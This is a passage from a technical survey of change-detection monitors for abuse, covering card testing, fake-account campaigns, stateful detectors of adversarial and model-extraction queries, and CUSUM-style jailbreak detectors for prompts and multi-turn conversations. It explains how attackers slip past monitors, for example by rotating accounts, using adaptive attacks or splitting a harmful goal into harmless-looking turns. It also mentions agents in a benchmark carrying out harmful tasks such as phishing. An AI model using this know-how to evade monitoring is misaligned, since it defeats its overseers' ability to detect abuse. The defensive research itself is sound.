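A bank looking at one card sees a single small payment, which is normal, while the shop's payment processor sees refusals rise suddenly across many cards. Suppose banks refuse 5% of honest payments and 80% of tests, and tests make up a tenth of the shop's traffic during an attack. The overall refusal rate then rises from 5% to 12.5%, which gives a relative entropy of 0.043 per payment. A CUSUM designed for that mixture, with the usual threshold of 13.8, would detect the attack after about 320 payments,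 about 32 of them tests.

An attacker can move to another shop before then, so payment networks monitor many shops together. Visa's monitoring programme added limits on enumeration in 2025. A shop exceeds them if it has at least 300,000 suspected enumeration attempts in a month and an enumeration ratio of at least 20%. These limits put pressure on careless shops but are much too slow to interrupt an individual attack.

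### Limited reviewers and late labels

Fraud teams usually can't investigate every suspicious payment. Bolton and Hand's review *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002) explains that statistical analysis rarely proves fraud on its own. The analysis produces a suspicion score, and investigators start with the highest scores. The number of staff then determines the number of alarms, and the team tries to find as much fraud as it can within that limit.

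Bolton and Hand also describe two ways to score accounts without examples of past fraud. Break-point analysis compares an account's recent spending with its own earlier spending. Peer-group analysis groups accounts that used to behave alike and flags any that starts to differ from the rest. If the whole group spends more before Christmas, no account is flagged. An AI provider could use peer groups to adjust for changes in use when a school term starts, though it would first need to find groups of customers whose use changes together.

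Dal Pozzolo and colleagues accounted for limited investigator time and delayed labels in *Credit Card Fraud Detection: A Realistic Modeling and a Novel Learning Strategy* (2018). They used more than 75 million card transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and assumed investigators could check 100 alerts a day. Investigators quickly label the payments they check, often by contacting the cardholder. Labels for all other payments come later, when cardholders dispute a charge or enough time passes without a dispute.

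The quick labels are recent but few, and they cover only payments the system had already flagged as suspicious. The late labels cover all payments but describe older fraud. If the two sets are mixed, the late labels outweigh the quick ones, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on each set and combined their scores, which made the daily alerts more accurate.

The same limit would be severe for the example AI service in which 10,000 honest specialists have a 5% flag rate. At the higher threshold, these specialists set off about 1,700 false alarms a week, compared with 20 real campaigns. A team that could review only 100 alarms a week, chosen at random, would find about one campaign. Ranking the alarms would help only if the score used to rank them separated attackers from specialists, and a score based on total evidence alone may not do that.

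### Accounts that act in step

Social networks had to find groups of accounts that looked normal individually. CopyCatch, a system that Beutel and colleagues described in 2013, searched Facebook for people who had bought or faked "likes". A single like is almost no evidence of fraud, so CopyCatch looked for groups of accounts that had liked the same set of pages and had liked each page at around the same time. Many honest people may like one popular page on the same day, but they are unlikely to do so again for a long list of unrelated pages.

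Cao and colleagues generalised this in 2014 with SynchroTrap. It counts two accounts' actions as matching if, for example, both upload photos from the same IP address within a short period. It then groups accounts that have a large share of matching actions. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it uncovered more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns.

Both systems exploit limits on what the attacker can do. Someone selling likes has to deliver them to particular pages by a deadline, using a limited number of accounts and internet addresses. They can spread the work out to avoid detection, but then each account earns less. The evidence is also exact, because the system can check whether two accounts liked the same page.

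### What carries over to AI models

An automated search for a jailbreak most resembles a port scan. The attacker usually has to fail many times before finding a prompt that works, as the automated attack BPJ did. Failed attempts are therefore more useful to an AI provider than to the supercomputing centre, where they are mostly background noise from strangers.

But each failure is weaker evidence. If the example classifier flags 1% of benign traffic, it would have to flag about 31% of attack queries to match the port-scan detector's relative entropy. An attacker may also need only a few attempts, like the intruder who found the open database.

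Port-scan detection is a looser parallel for other campaigns. Attacks on image classifiers produce near-identical inputs instead of visible failures. Model extraction involves no failures, but it involves many questions about the same ability, so systems like SynchroTrap are a better precedent for it.

Repetition is harder to recognise in language, however. An attacker can ask for the same thing in thousands of ways, so a monitor needs a standard for how similar two prompts must be to count as a match. A loose standard will group unrelated honest customers, and a strict one will miss reworded copies. Refusals are also less consistent than failed connections, because their meaning changes whenever the provider updates its classifier.

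The port-scan detector treats each internet address separately, so a scanner who changes address after three failures never reaches the threshold. New accounts pose the same problem for AI providers. Card testers at least use up a card number each time a bank blocks one, but if an AI account requires little more than an email address, the provider has to link accounts or make them harder to open.

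AI providers also lack the reports that banks get from cardholders, who can dispute a strange charge even if the bank's detector missed it. Nobody notifies the provider when a jailbreak succeeds or a competitor trains on a model's answers. The provider can label the campaigns it investigates, but those it misses may stay in its records as benign traffic and distort the monitor's next calibration. Staged attacks can show whether the monitor catches known methods, but not how many real campaigns it has missed.

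## Can a memory of past queries reveal the search for inputs that fool a classifier?

Researchers have tested stateful detectors mostly on image classifiers, where the search for an adversarial example usually produces a long series of near-copies of one image. A good detector has to recognise these series without flagging honest customers who also send similar images.

### Why the search repeats itself

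Without the model's weights, an attacker has to estimate which small change to a picture $x$ would most raise the score of the wrong label. Let $s(x)$ be the score that the service returns for that label. The attacker adds faint random patterns $u_1,\dots,u_n$ to the picture, one at a time, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[s(x+\sigma u_i)-s(x)\bigr]\,u_i$$

The estimate $\hat g$ points towards patterns that raise the score and away from those that lower it. The attacker then moves the picture a short way along $\hat g$ and starts again. The strength of the patterns, $\sigma$, has to be small because the slope at $x$ describes the model only close to $x$. Each round therefore sends $n$ near-copies of one picture, and the next round sends near-copies of an only slightly different picture.

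If the service returns only labels, the attacker also has to estimate each score. One attack that Chen and colleagues tested does this by sending 50 slightly altered copies and counting how many get the desired label. With four patterns, a single step takes 200 queries.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compared three attacks with benign traffic on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than two random benign photographs. On 32-by-32-pixel images, the median number of queries needed for success ranged from 760 to 6,447 across attacks.

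### Three early detectors

Three detectors from 2018 to 2020 set the pattern for later work, but newer attacks and defences have overtaken them.

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, were trying to catch model extraction. The copying attacks of the time began with natural pictures and then sent artificial variants at a controlled distance from earlier ones, and PRADA looks for that artificial spacing. For each new query, it finds the distance to the nearest stored query from the same account with the same predicted label, and adds the distance to a list. It stores the new query only if it isn't unusually close to the others. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops the extreme ones and tests whether the rest follow a bell curve, as distances between random points roughly do. The test statistic, called Shapiro-Wilk, is

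$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\,d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ are the distances sorted by size, $\bar d$ is their average, and the constants $a_i$ are based on where sorted values from a bell curve are expected to fall. $W$ is near 1 when the distances follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms and caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries. Both attacks began with 100 natural pictures, so PRADA caught them after 20 to 40 artificial ones. Road signs were harder because a car approaching a sign sends a series of pictures that are close to one another and far from the pictures in any other series. The distances between pictures therefore don't follow a bell curve even when there is no attack. The threshold that avoided all false alarms missed one of the four attacks,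 and a stricter threshold caught all four but raised many false alarms for the car.

PRADA tests every distance since the account's first query, so a long period of normal use would dilute the evidence from a later attack. It also relies on the attacker using artificial pictures. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA is unsuitable for detecting more general copying attacks, including one that queries the model with ordinary pictures from other collections.

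The detector by Chen and colleagues, from 2019, targets the search for adversarial examples directly. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would be unreliable, because shifting a picture slightly changes most of its pixels. They therefore trained a network to turn each picture into 256 numbers, called its encoding, by minimizing

$$\lVert e_i-e_p\rVert^2+\max\bigl(0,\;m^2-\lVert e_j-e_n\rVert^2\bigr)$$

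The first term pulls together the encodings of a picture ($e_i$) and an altered copy of it ($e_p$), such as a rotated or brightened one. The other term pushes the encodings of two different pictures ($e_j$ and $e_n$) at least $m$ apart. The detector compares its threshold with the average distance from a new query's encoding to the 50 nearest encodings in the account's history, and it clears the history after each alarm. Using fewer neighbours would allow an earlier alarm, but keeping the same false positive rate would then require a lower threshold, which an attacker could more easily stay above.

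One attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, while another needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both set off about one alarm per 51 queries, the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 stored pictures before it can check the next one. If the attacker loses an account with every alarm, producing a single altered picture takes hundreds of accounts. Chen and colleagues also tried variants that disguised the near-copies, and the successful ones still set off at least 82 alarms on average.

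The false-positive rate of 0.1% is less impressive, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too high in practice. On the example service, it would produce up to 100,000 false alarms a week, compared with about 100 for the CUSUM on classifier flags.

Blacklight, from 2020, assumes that attackers can easily get new accounts, so it keeps one store for all of them. It processes each picture in four steps:

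1. It sorts the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide. This removes most faint changes.
2. It slides a window of 20 values along the picture and computes a hash of each window, a number that changes completely if any value in the window changes. A 32-by-32 colour picture gives 3,053 hashes. A secret random value goes into each hash so that outsiders can't predict it.
3. It keeps the 50 highest-ranked hashes as the picture's fingerprint. Near-copies have mostly the same hashes, so they also have mostly the same top 50.
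4. It flags the picture if more than 25 of these hashes match a single stored fingerprint.

Suppose the speckle on account 5521's stop signs changes every value by one level. About one value in 50 then moves to another bin, so about two thirds of the windows stay the same, and roughly 33 of the 50 hashes match.

Blacklight flagged four of the five attacks after two to seven queries. It flagged the fifth, Boundary, after 19 to 48. Boundary starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and gradually makes it resemble the original. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign test pictures. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

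Chen and colleagues' detector flagged less than 2% of the attack queries in the same comparison, and attackers who continued after each alarm succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The percentage flagged is low because the detector clears its history after each alarm. The comparison also assumes that bans cost the attacker nothing, whereas Chen and colleagues designed their detector on the assumption that they do cost something.

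Blacklight stores earlier queries and flags a new query if it matches any one of them, just as a Shewhart control chart signals an alarm after a single measurement outside its limits. This makes it very fast when near-copies are obvious, but because it doesn't accumulate evidence across queries, a series of weaker resemblances never triggers an alarm.

### Malware classifiers

A malware classifier often works from a list of yes-or-no features, such as which system functions a program calls. An attacker can disguise a malicious program by adding features from harmless programs, sometimes many at once, so successive versions may differ too much to look like near-copies.

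Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, found that earlier stateful detectors protected malware classifiers poorly. In most cases, attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time, and PRADA flagged a large share of harmless programs. MalProtect calculates six scores for each query, covering its distance from earlier queries, the features it shares with them, how many features it has, and how poorly a network trained to compress and rebuild normal programs can rebuild it. A small model trained on staged attacks combines the scores into a decision. If it detects an attack, the service returns "malware", so the attacker can't easily tell that the attack was detected.

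When attackers knew the classifier's training data, MalProtect cut their average success rate to between 5% and 13%, down from highs of 84% to 94% depending on the collection of programs. It detected attacks after about two to six queries. Its decisions depended most on the rebuilding score and less on the similarity scores.

### The trade-off between detection and false positives

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive a limit on the detection rate $\alpha^{det}$ that a similarity detector can reach for a given false-positive rate $\alpha^{fp}$. In slightly simplified notation, the limit is

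$$\alpha^{det}\;\le\;P\!\left(\lVert\delta\rVert\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the random noise that the attacker adds to a picture, and $M$ is the average distance between two natural pictures. The detector compares features extracted from the pictures, and $K_U$ and $K_L$ are the largest and smallest factors by which this extraction can scale a distance. The limit falls as $\delta$ grows and rises as $M$ grows.

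The limit is a very loose guide to real detectors. It falls well below 100% only when the noise is larger than the typical distance between two unrelated pictures, and real attack queries are many times closer together than that. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% also changes $1/(1-\alpha^{fp})$ by only about 1%. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a detector that catches nearly all attacks with very few false positives.

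Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, a similar detector that compares texture patterns, on up to a million pictures. Catching more attack queries always meant more false positives, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker added more noise to the near-copies. But more noise also made each near-copy less useful, because it gave the attacker a worse estimate of which way to change the picture.

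The theorem's false-positive rate is the chance that two natural pictures match, but a real detector compares each new picture with every stored picture. If unrelated pictures match once in a million comparisons, independently of one another, a new benign picture has a 63% chance of matching at least one of a million stored pictures. The example service receives about 14 million queries a day. If it kept one day's pictures in a shared store, flagging at most 0.1% of benign queries would require unrelated pictures to match no more than about once in 14 billion comparisons. A low false-positive rate on a test set of 10,000 or 50,000 pictures doesn't show that a detector can achieve this.

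### Adaptive attacks and a reply

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Query Provenance Analysis* that stateful detectors had reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks to as little as 0%, but that adaptive attacks published in 2023 succeeded against them at least 99% of the time.

Their reply is to judge a whole chain of queries instead of the closest match. Query Provenance Analysis links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is too low to mean anything. The links gradually connect an attacker's queries into a tree, because the search repeatedly samples around one picture and then moves on to another. Benign queries mostly stay separate or form small, irregular groups. The detector adds up the similarities of all the links in each group:

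$$\mathrm{PAS}(G)=\sum_{e\in G} w_e$$

Here $w_e$ is the similarity on link $e$, and PAS stands for provenance anomaly score. A sum works better than an average because an attacker who makes each query less similar still has to send many queries. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high sums, and a neural network then checks whether their shape looks like an attack.

In the researchers' tests, adaptive attacks succeeded 4% of the time against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. It flagged 0.04% of benign queries. It took about 20 queries instead of 5 to detect an ordinary attack, but this delay matters little because most of the attacks needed hundreds or thousands of queries to succeed.

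The test probably overstates how well the system works, for two reasons. The researchers trained the neural network on the same types of attack that they later used to test it. They also used adaptive attacks designed for detectors that look at the closest match, and an attacker who knew about the sums might do better. The system deletes its groups every 24 hours, which limits storage but may let a slow attack escape detection.

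### Adding the time pattern of the scores

The model's scores can help distinguish near-copies produced by an attacker's search from those produced by a fixed camera. The attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to move in a consistent direction, whereas a camera's frames aren't chosen to affect the scores.

In June 2026, researchers at the National University of Singapore used this difference in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Their detector first groups similar queries, using randomised fingerprints related to Blacklight's. When a group has at least 15 queries, the detector takes the label that the model gave the first picture and looks at that label's score for every picture in the group. It then applies the Ljung-Box test, which measures whether later scores depend on earlier ones:

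$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $r_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ queries apart, and $m$ is the largest gap considered. The detector flags the group when independent scores would have less than a 2.5% probability of producing a $Q$ that large. The provider can calculate the scores internally, so the method also works if customers see only labels.

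The main test mixed 50 queries from each attack with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The next table gives averages over five attacks.

| Detector | Attack queries caught, small pictures | Benign queries flagged, small pictures | Attack queries caught, photographs | Benign queries flagged, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
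| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity plus time pattern | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The time pattern helps. With its default settings, Blacklight couldn't tell the camera stills from an attack, and when tuned to ignore them, it missed a third to almost half of the attack queries. The new detector detected attacks after about 20 queries on small pictures and 45 on photographs. In a small test with 20 pictures of each kind, the adaptive attacks from 2023 never succeeded against its similarity stage within 50,000 queries. But that test was easier for the detector than the one for Query Provenance Analysis, since the same attacks succeeded against Blacklight at most 55% of the time.

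A 6% false-positive rate would be unworkable on a large service. The paper defines this rate both as the share of benign queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are benign, but only the first definition fits the published numbers. At 6%, the detector would flag six million benign queries a week on the example service. If 20 campaigns each sent 1,000 queries and the detector caught them all, about one flagged query in 300 would come from an attacker. The rate was 9% for one of the attacks. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false positives, since camera stills made up more than a quarter of the benign test pictures, but even a 0.1% rate would mean 100,000 false positives a week.

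The main test also shuffled the camera stills, which removed any time pattern. A separate test used successive frames, and the detector flagged none of the 300 benign sequences. Only 100 of those came from cameras, though, so the true rate of false alarms for cameras could still be about 3%. A car approaching a road sign would be a harder case, because the classifier probably becomes steadily more confident as the sign gets larger, and the Ljung-Box test detects steady rises.

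Repeated testing could cause further false alarms. The detector retests each group as it grows, and each test has roughly a 2.5% chance of flagging scores that have no time pattern. If a camera runs all day, the detector runs many of these tests. An anytime-valid test would limit the total risk of a false alarm.

### Feeding similarity into a CUSUM

A CUSUM could use how closely each new query resembles a stored one, instead of only checking whether the resemblance passes a threshold. For example, the monitor could count how many of the 50 hashes in a new fingerprint match the closest stored fingerprint. We could estimate how often each count occurs in benign traffic and in staged attacks, then use the log-likelihood ratio to weight each count in the CUSUM.

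Suppose an attacker's queries never share more than 25 hashes with earlier ones, so Blacklight flags none of them. Suppose also that 40% of them share between 10 and 25 hashes, compared with 2% of benign queries. Each of these partial matches adds $\ln(0.40/0.02)=3.00$ to the CUSUM total, and every other query subtracts 0.49. The total rises by an average of 0.90 per attack query (the relative entropy), so a CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8 would detect the attack after about 15 queries. Lowering Blacklight's threshold to 10 hashes would also catch this attacker, but it would flag two million benign queries a week on the example service. The CUSUM would raise at most about 100 false alarms a week if benign matches were independent.

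The scores are not independent, however. Nearly every frame from a fixed camera resembles the one before, and five partial matches in a row are enough to trigger this CUSUM. The weights would therefore need to use other evidence to distinguish cameras from attackers, such as the pattern of scores over time. One option is to train a classifier on both the scores and this pattern, then convert its output into a log-likelihood ratio.

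A shared store complicates the calculation further. Chance matches become more common as the store fills up, so a partial match just after the daily reset is stronger evidence than the same match later in the day. The monitor also needs a rule for which queries from different accounts count toward the same total.

Query Provenance Analysis comes closest to a CUSUM, because it forms such groups and adds up the similarities within them. But its sums never fall between daily resets, so a picture that thousands of honest people send could get a high score. A CUSUM would subtract the similarity that is normal for benign traffic.

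None of the detectors described here runs a CUSUM on similarity scores, so their results can't show whether the predicted delay of 15 queries would hold in practice. A convincing test would need a store of past queries as large as a real service's, successive frames from moving and fixed cameras, and attackers who know how the CUSUM works.

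## Can change detection catch an attack within one prompt or conversation?

Researchers have tried CUSUM on chat models, but on much shorter streams than an account's history. One detector treats a single prompt as a stream of tokens, and others treat a conversation as a stream of turns. The change point is where an ordinary request becomes an attack. Such a detector can help even when there is no probing campaign to detect, because an attacker who has practised on a substitute model may send the deployed one only the finished prompt.

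### Inside a single prompt

Some automated attacks add a suffix to a request that the model would normally refuse, then adjust the suffix piece by piece until the model complies. Early suffixes looked like gibberish, so filters could catch them by their high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Newer attacks also optimise for fluency, so their suffixes can read like normal prose.

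Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look instead for a lasting change in the model's uncertainty. At each position in the prompt, the model gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p_t(v)$. The entropy of these probabilities is

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

Next-token entropy is near zero when the model gives one token almost all the probability, and high when many continuations are plausible. An attacker who wants a fluent suffix needs plausible tokens to choose from, which may be why these suffixes tend to raise the entropy.

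Their detector, CPD Online, takes its baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the provider places before every user's message. It calculates the median entropy $m$ over the system prompt and a typical distance $s$ from that median, which a few extreme tokens can't distort much. For each token of the user's message, it then computes

$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-m}{s},\qquad W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t)$$

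and raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. The suspicious text probably begins just after the last time $W_t$ was zero. The model produces the necessary probabilities anyway, so the detector costs the provider almost nothing to run.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on six open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,012 attack prompts from five families of automated attack and 1,012 harmless prompts for each model. They chose harmless prompts that matched the perplexity of the fluent attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity detected attacks about as well as chance. The main competing method was windowed perplexity, which splits a prompt into short windows and scores it by the least predictable one.

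The comparison uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging every prompt in this test would score 0.67. CPD Online scored between 0.77 and 0.85, and the best windowed detector for each model scored between 0.74 and 0.83. CPD Online's advantage was largest on Llama 2 7B, where it scored 0.82 against 0.74, and it had almost no advantage on Vicuna 7B.

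A further experiment on Llama 2 7B shows where the gain comes from by comparing the entropy with the token loss, which measures how unexpected each actual token was.

| Signal | F1 using the highest single token | F1 using CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Token loss | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Accumulating evidence helped with both token loss and entropy, and it mattered more than the choice of signal. Token loss did better than entropy, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

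CUSUM also located the attacks well. On the same model, 80% of the prompts that set off CPD Online were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix, and the other 20% were harmless. For windowed perplexity, only 17% to 46% of alarms were cleanly inside a suffix, partly because a window often straddles the suffix's boundary.

But half of the test prompts were attacks, so these figures imply that CPD Online flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless prompts. On a smaller test set, it flagged 18% to 29% of them. At a false alarm rate of one fifth, the example service would get about 20 million false alarms from its 100 million queries a week.

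That rules it out as an alarm, though it could still be used to select prompts for closer inspection. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran it before Llama Guard, a safety classifier that takes about half a second per prompt, on 17,297 prompts, of which 4% were attacks. Skipping the classifier for low-scoring prompts avoided 17% to 22% of the calls at the setting with the best F1, and 34% to 42% at a setting that was nearly as good.

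CPD Online lost its advantage over windowed perplexity when the attack was new. It did slightly worse than the best windowed detector on an attack family that was left out when the threshold was set. An attack written in plain language, with no suffix, may produce no change in entropy.

CUSUM's guarantees don't carry over either, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens depend on each other. Subtracting the median also leaves the benign average near zero instead of clearly below it, so doubling the threshold only about quadruples the average run to a false alarm. A long pasted document is therefore more likely to set off a false alarm than a short question.

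### Across the turns of a conversation

An attacker can also start with harmless questions and work towards the forbidden request over several turns. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) aims to raise the alarm before the model complies. It defines the compliance point as the first turn at which at least two of three safety classifiers judge the model's answer harmful. The lead is the number of turns from the alarm to that point. Even a lead of zero is in time, because SafeDream checks each message before the model answers it.

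SafeDream reads the internal state of the chat model, here Qwen2.5-7B, after it has processed the conversation so far. It reduces that state to 69 numbers, five of which measure directions associated with refusing requests. A small network turns these numbers into a risk $r_t$ between 0 and 1. SafeDream then converts the risk to log-odds, subtracts the benign average $\kappa$, and accumulates:

$$G_t=\max\!\left(0,\;G_{t-1}+\ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}-\kappa\right)$$

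Suppose the benign average corresponds to a risk of 5%, or log-odds of −2.94. A turn with a risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85 and adds 2.10 to the total. Three such turns add 6.3, although the model would probably not refuse a request with a 30% risk.

If the total is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream runs an extra check. A second small network, trained to predict how the 69 numbers change from turn to turn, simulates eight three-turn continuations in which the user behaves like an attacker and eight in which the user behaves normally. If the simulated attacks push the total much higher than the normal continuations do, SafeDream treats the conversation as vulnerable and raises the alarm early.

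The table gives the results on three collections of attacks. For each attack, the researchers had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic, so that the topic alone couldn't reveal the attack.

| Test collection | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged | Average lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 89% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| SafeDialBench | 92% | 6.6% | 1.20 |
| SafeMTData | 90% | 8.0% | 1.06 |

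Five ordinary safety classifiers, which judged each turn separately, all had a negative average lead. The best competitor, a version of the chat model retrained to resist attacks, had a lead of 0.38 turns and a false-positive rate of 5.9% on XGuard-Train.

CUSUM reduced SafeDream's false alarms. Without it, SafeDream caught 94% of attacks on XGuard-Train with a lead of 1.49 turns, but flagged 13.8% of benign conversations. The simulated continuations provided most of the early warning, since removing them cut the lead to 0.53 turns.

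The lead depends heavily on what counts as compliance. If one classifier's verdict is enough, the average lead on XGuard-Train falls from 1.11 to −1.53, so the alarm typically comes after the first answer that any classifier considered harmful. The lead is also undefined for an attack that never sets off an alarm, so the average presumably leaves out the 11% of attacks that were missed.

The false-positive rates may be too low as well. Yan and colleagues regenerated any benign conversation in which one of the three classifiers flagged a turn, which removed the honest users most likely to trigger false alarms, such as the crime novelist. They also trained and tested the detector on the same kinds of attack against a single chat model.

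### Learning what to remember

CUSUM combines turns by a fixed rule. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to learn how to combine them. They work at Highflame, the company that develops the system.

DeepContext first converts each user message into a list of numbers $e_t$ that represents its meaning. A recurrent network then updates a memory $h_t$:

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\tilde h_t$$

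Here $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new memory based on the latest message and the old memory. The gate $z_t$, also computed from both, sets how much of each memory entry to replace, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A final network estimates the risk from the memory and the latest message. The system can learn that one question raises the risk only when it follows another, whereas a CUSUM on scores computed separately for each turn gives a question the same weight wherever it comes.

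Albrethsen and colleagues trained it on about 437,000 conversations and tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 benign conversations. It caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct, which implies about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the benign conversations. Its F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of nine other systems. It took 19 milliseconds per turn.

Giving a large safety model the whole conversation did not work as well. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.42 with the full history and 0.51 with only the last five turns, perhaps because the harmless early turns obscured the later ones.

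DeepContext raised its alarm after 4.24 turns on average, in attacks with a median length of seven turns. Albrethsen and colleagues did not record when the chat model complied, so we can't tell how many alarms came before it did. Qwen3Guard, another system they tested, averaged 3.12 turns but caught only 36% of the attacks, probably the obvious ones.

DeepContext had a lower false-positive rate than SafeDream, but the two were tested on different conversations, so these rates can't be used to rank them. Two of the six attack sources in the DeepContext test had also supplied training data, although the individual conversations were different. A provider using a learned memory also can't calculate the false-alarm rate from the threshold, so it has to measure that rate on its own traffic.

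Neither system is accurate enough for a large service to act on alarms from single conversations. With one conversation per account, the example service would get 35,000 false alarms a week at a false-positive rate of 3.5% and 79,000 at 7.9%.

### When every turn looks harmless

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) reports the least favourable result for CUSUM. The audit covered 6,000 four-turn conversations with six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attacks split a harmful goal into polite, fluent questions. Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 (42.1%) ended in a jailbreak, and the CUSUM monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those.

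That is about 12%. The monitor raised an alarm in 13.8% of all conversations, so flagging the same number at random would have caught slightly more jailbreaks. The alarm rate also did not track how vulnerable each model was. Jailbreaks succeeded 76% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, and the monitor flagged 13% of its conversations, while they succeeded 21% of the time against Gemma 4, and the monitor flagged 27%.

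The audit attributes the failure to an unmet drift condition, because the scores did not average above zero once the attack started. Each turn looked about as harmless as a normal question, so the total stayed near zero. The optimality theorem is correct but did not apply here. In the delay formula $h/D$, the relative entropy per turn, $D$, was close to zero, so the expected delay was far longer than the conversation.

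Even a good scorer would have little time to detect an attack in four turns. If the scores are true log-likelihood ratios, a threshold of 4.6 limits false alarms to 4% of benign four-turn conversations. The total has to rise by an average of 1.15 per turn to reach that threshold within four turns, which is eight times what the example classifier's flags provide.

Several features of the audit limit what we can conclude from it:

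- The researchers chose the CUSUM and its scorers themselves. The published monitor on which they based it doesn't specify how to accumulate evidence, and its developers reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark.
- Half of the conversations used a scorer that looks for keywords and half used a language model, but the audit reports only the combined result. A keyword scorer could hardly be expected to notice a polite paraphrase, so the language model may have done better than 12%.
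- The audit infers the lack of upward drift from the missing alarms. It doesn't report the average score per turn, which would test the explanation directly.
- The conversations without a jailbreak appear to be failed attacks. An alarm on one of them is arguably correct, so the 15% alarm rate in that group isn't a false-alarm rate for ordinary users.
- All of the models ran locally, without the other safeguards of a hosted service. On the other hand, the attackers didn't know about the monitor and made no effort to avoid it.

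The diagnosis is still plausible, and SafeDream's experiments give it some support. To check whether the order of turns mattered, Yan and colleagues trained networks to distinguish attacks from benign conversations on the same topics. A network that scored each turn independently ranked an attack above a benign conversation only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that processed the turns in order did so 91% of the time, but only 63% when the researchers shuffled the turns.

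So the evidence may lie in how the turns relate to each other. Someone who asks when a building closes is probably planning a visit, but the same question is more suspicious after questions about the guards and cameras. Lai's extension of CUSUM to dependent data can use these relationships, but the defender has to estimate how probable each turn is with and without an attack.

A language model can read the whole conversation after every turn and estimate the probability that it is an attack. If the estimates are accurate, the change in log-odds from one turn to the next equals the weight of evidence from the new turn, so the latest log-odds already include the evidence from every turn. A CUSUM that adds the full log-odds at every turn therefore counts early evidence several times. SafeDream has a version of this problem because each of its scores reflects the whole conversation so far, and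 its threshold has to be set from data rather than from the formula.

### Do better scorers change the picture?

The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues suggests that monitors can at least tell attacks from normal use. It contains about 6,200 records of AI agents carrying out tasks with tools such as email and web search. In some records, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, with a median of seven. The monitors are language models that rate how suspicious each step is on a scale from 1 to 10.

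Even a monitor given only the agent's current message gave harmful runs a higher peak score than benign ones 90% of the time. This rose to 96% when the monitor was given the whole run. These results are much better than the audit's, but the tasks were easier to judge, because an agent that sends a phishing email has done something visibly harmful, while a chat model that answers a polite question may not have.

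Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came at the right moment. They define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. In the next table, each monitor is allowed to flag at most 10% of benign runs. The threshold is chosen to give the best result in each column, so it can differ between the two.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful runs caught | First flag inside the harm window |
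|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| The whole run, for the intent behind the requests | 96% | 17% |
| The whole run, for the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model picks out of the run | 93% | 50% |

Nearly all of the badly timed flags came too early. The timing figures are also somewhat too high, because they fell by about 12 percentage points on average when the thresholds were fixed in advance on separate data.

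An early flag is a smaller problem than a late one for a provider trying to stop an attacker. Most of the early flags the researchers inspected fell on preparatory steps. The benchmark counts these flags as errors because they interrupt an agent that has done nothing harmful yet. It also counts a flag as an error when the agent refuses the harmful request at the first harmful step, and most monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of such runs. But someone watching for a probing campaign would want to record a refused attempt, even if it doesn't justify interrupting the agent.

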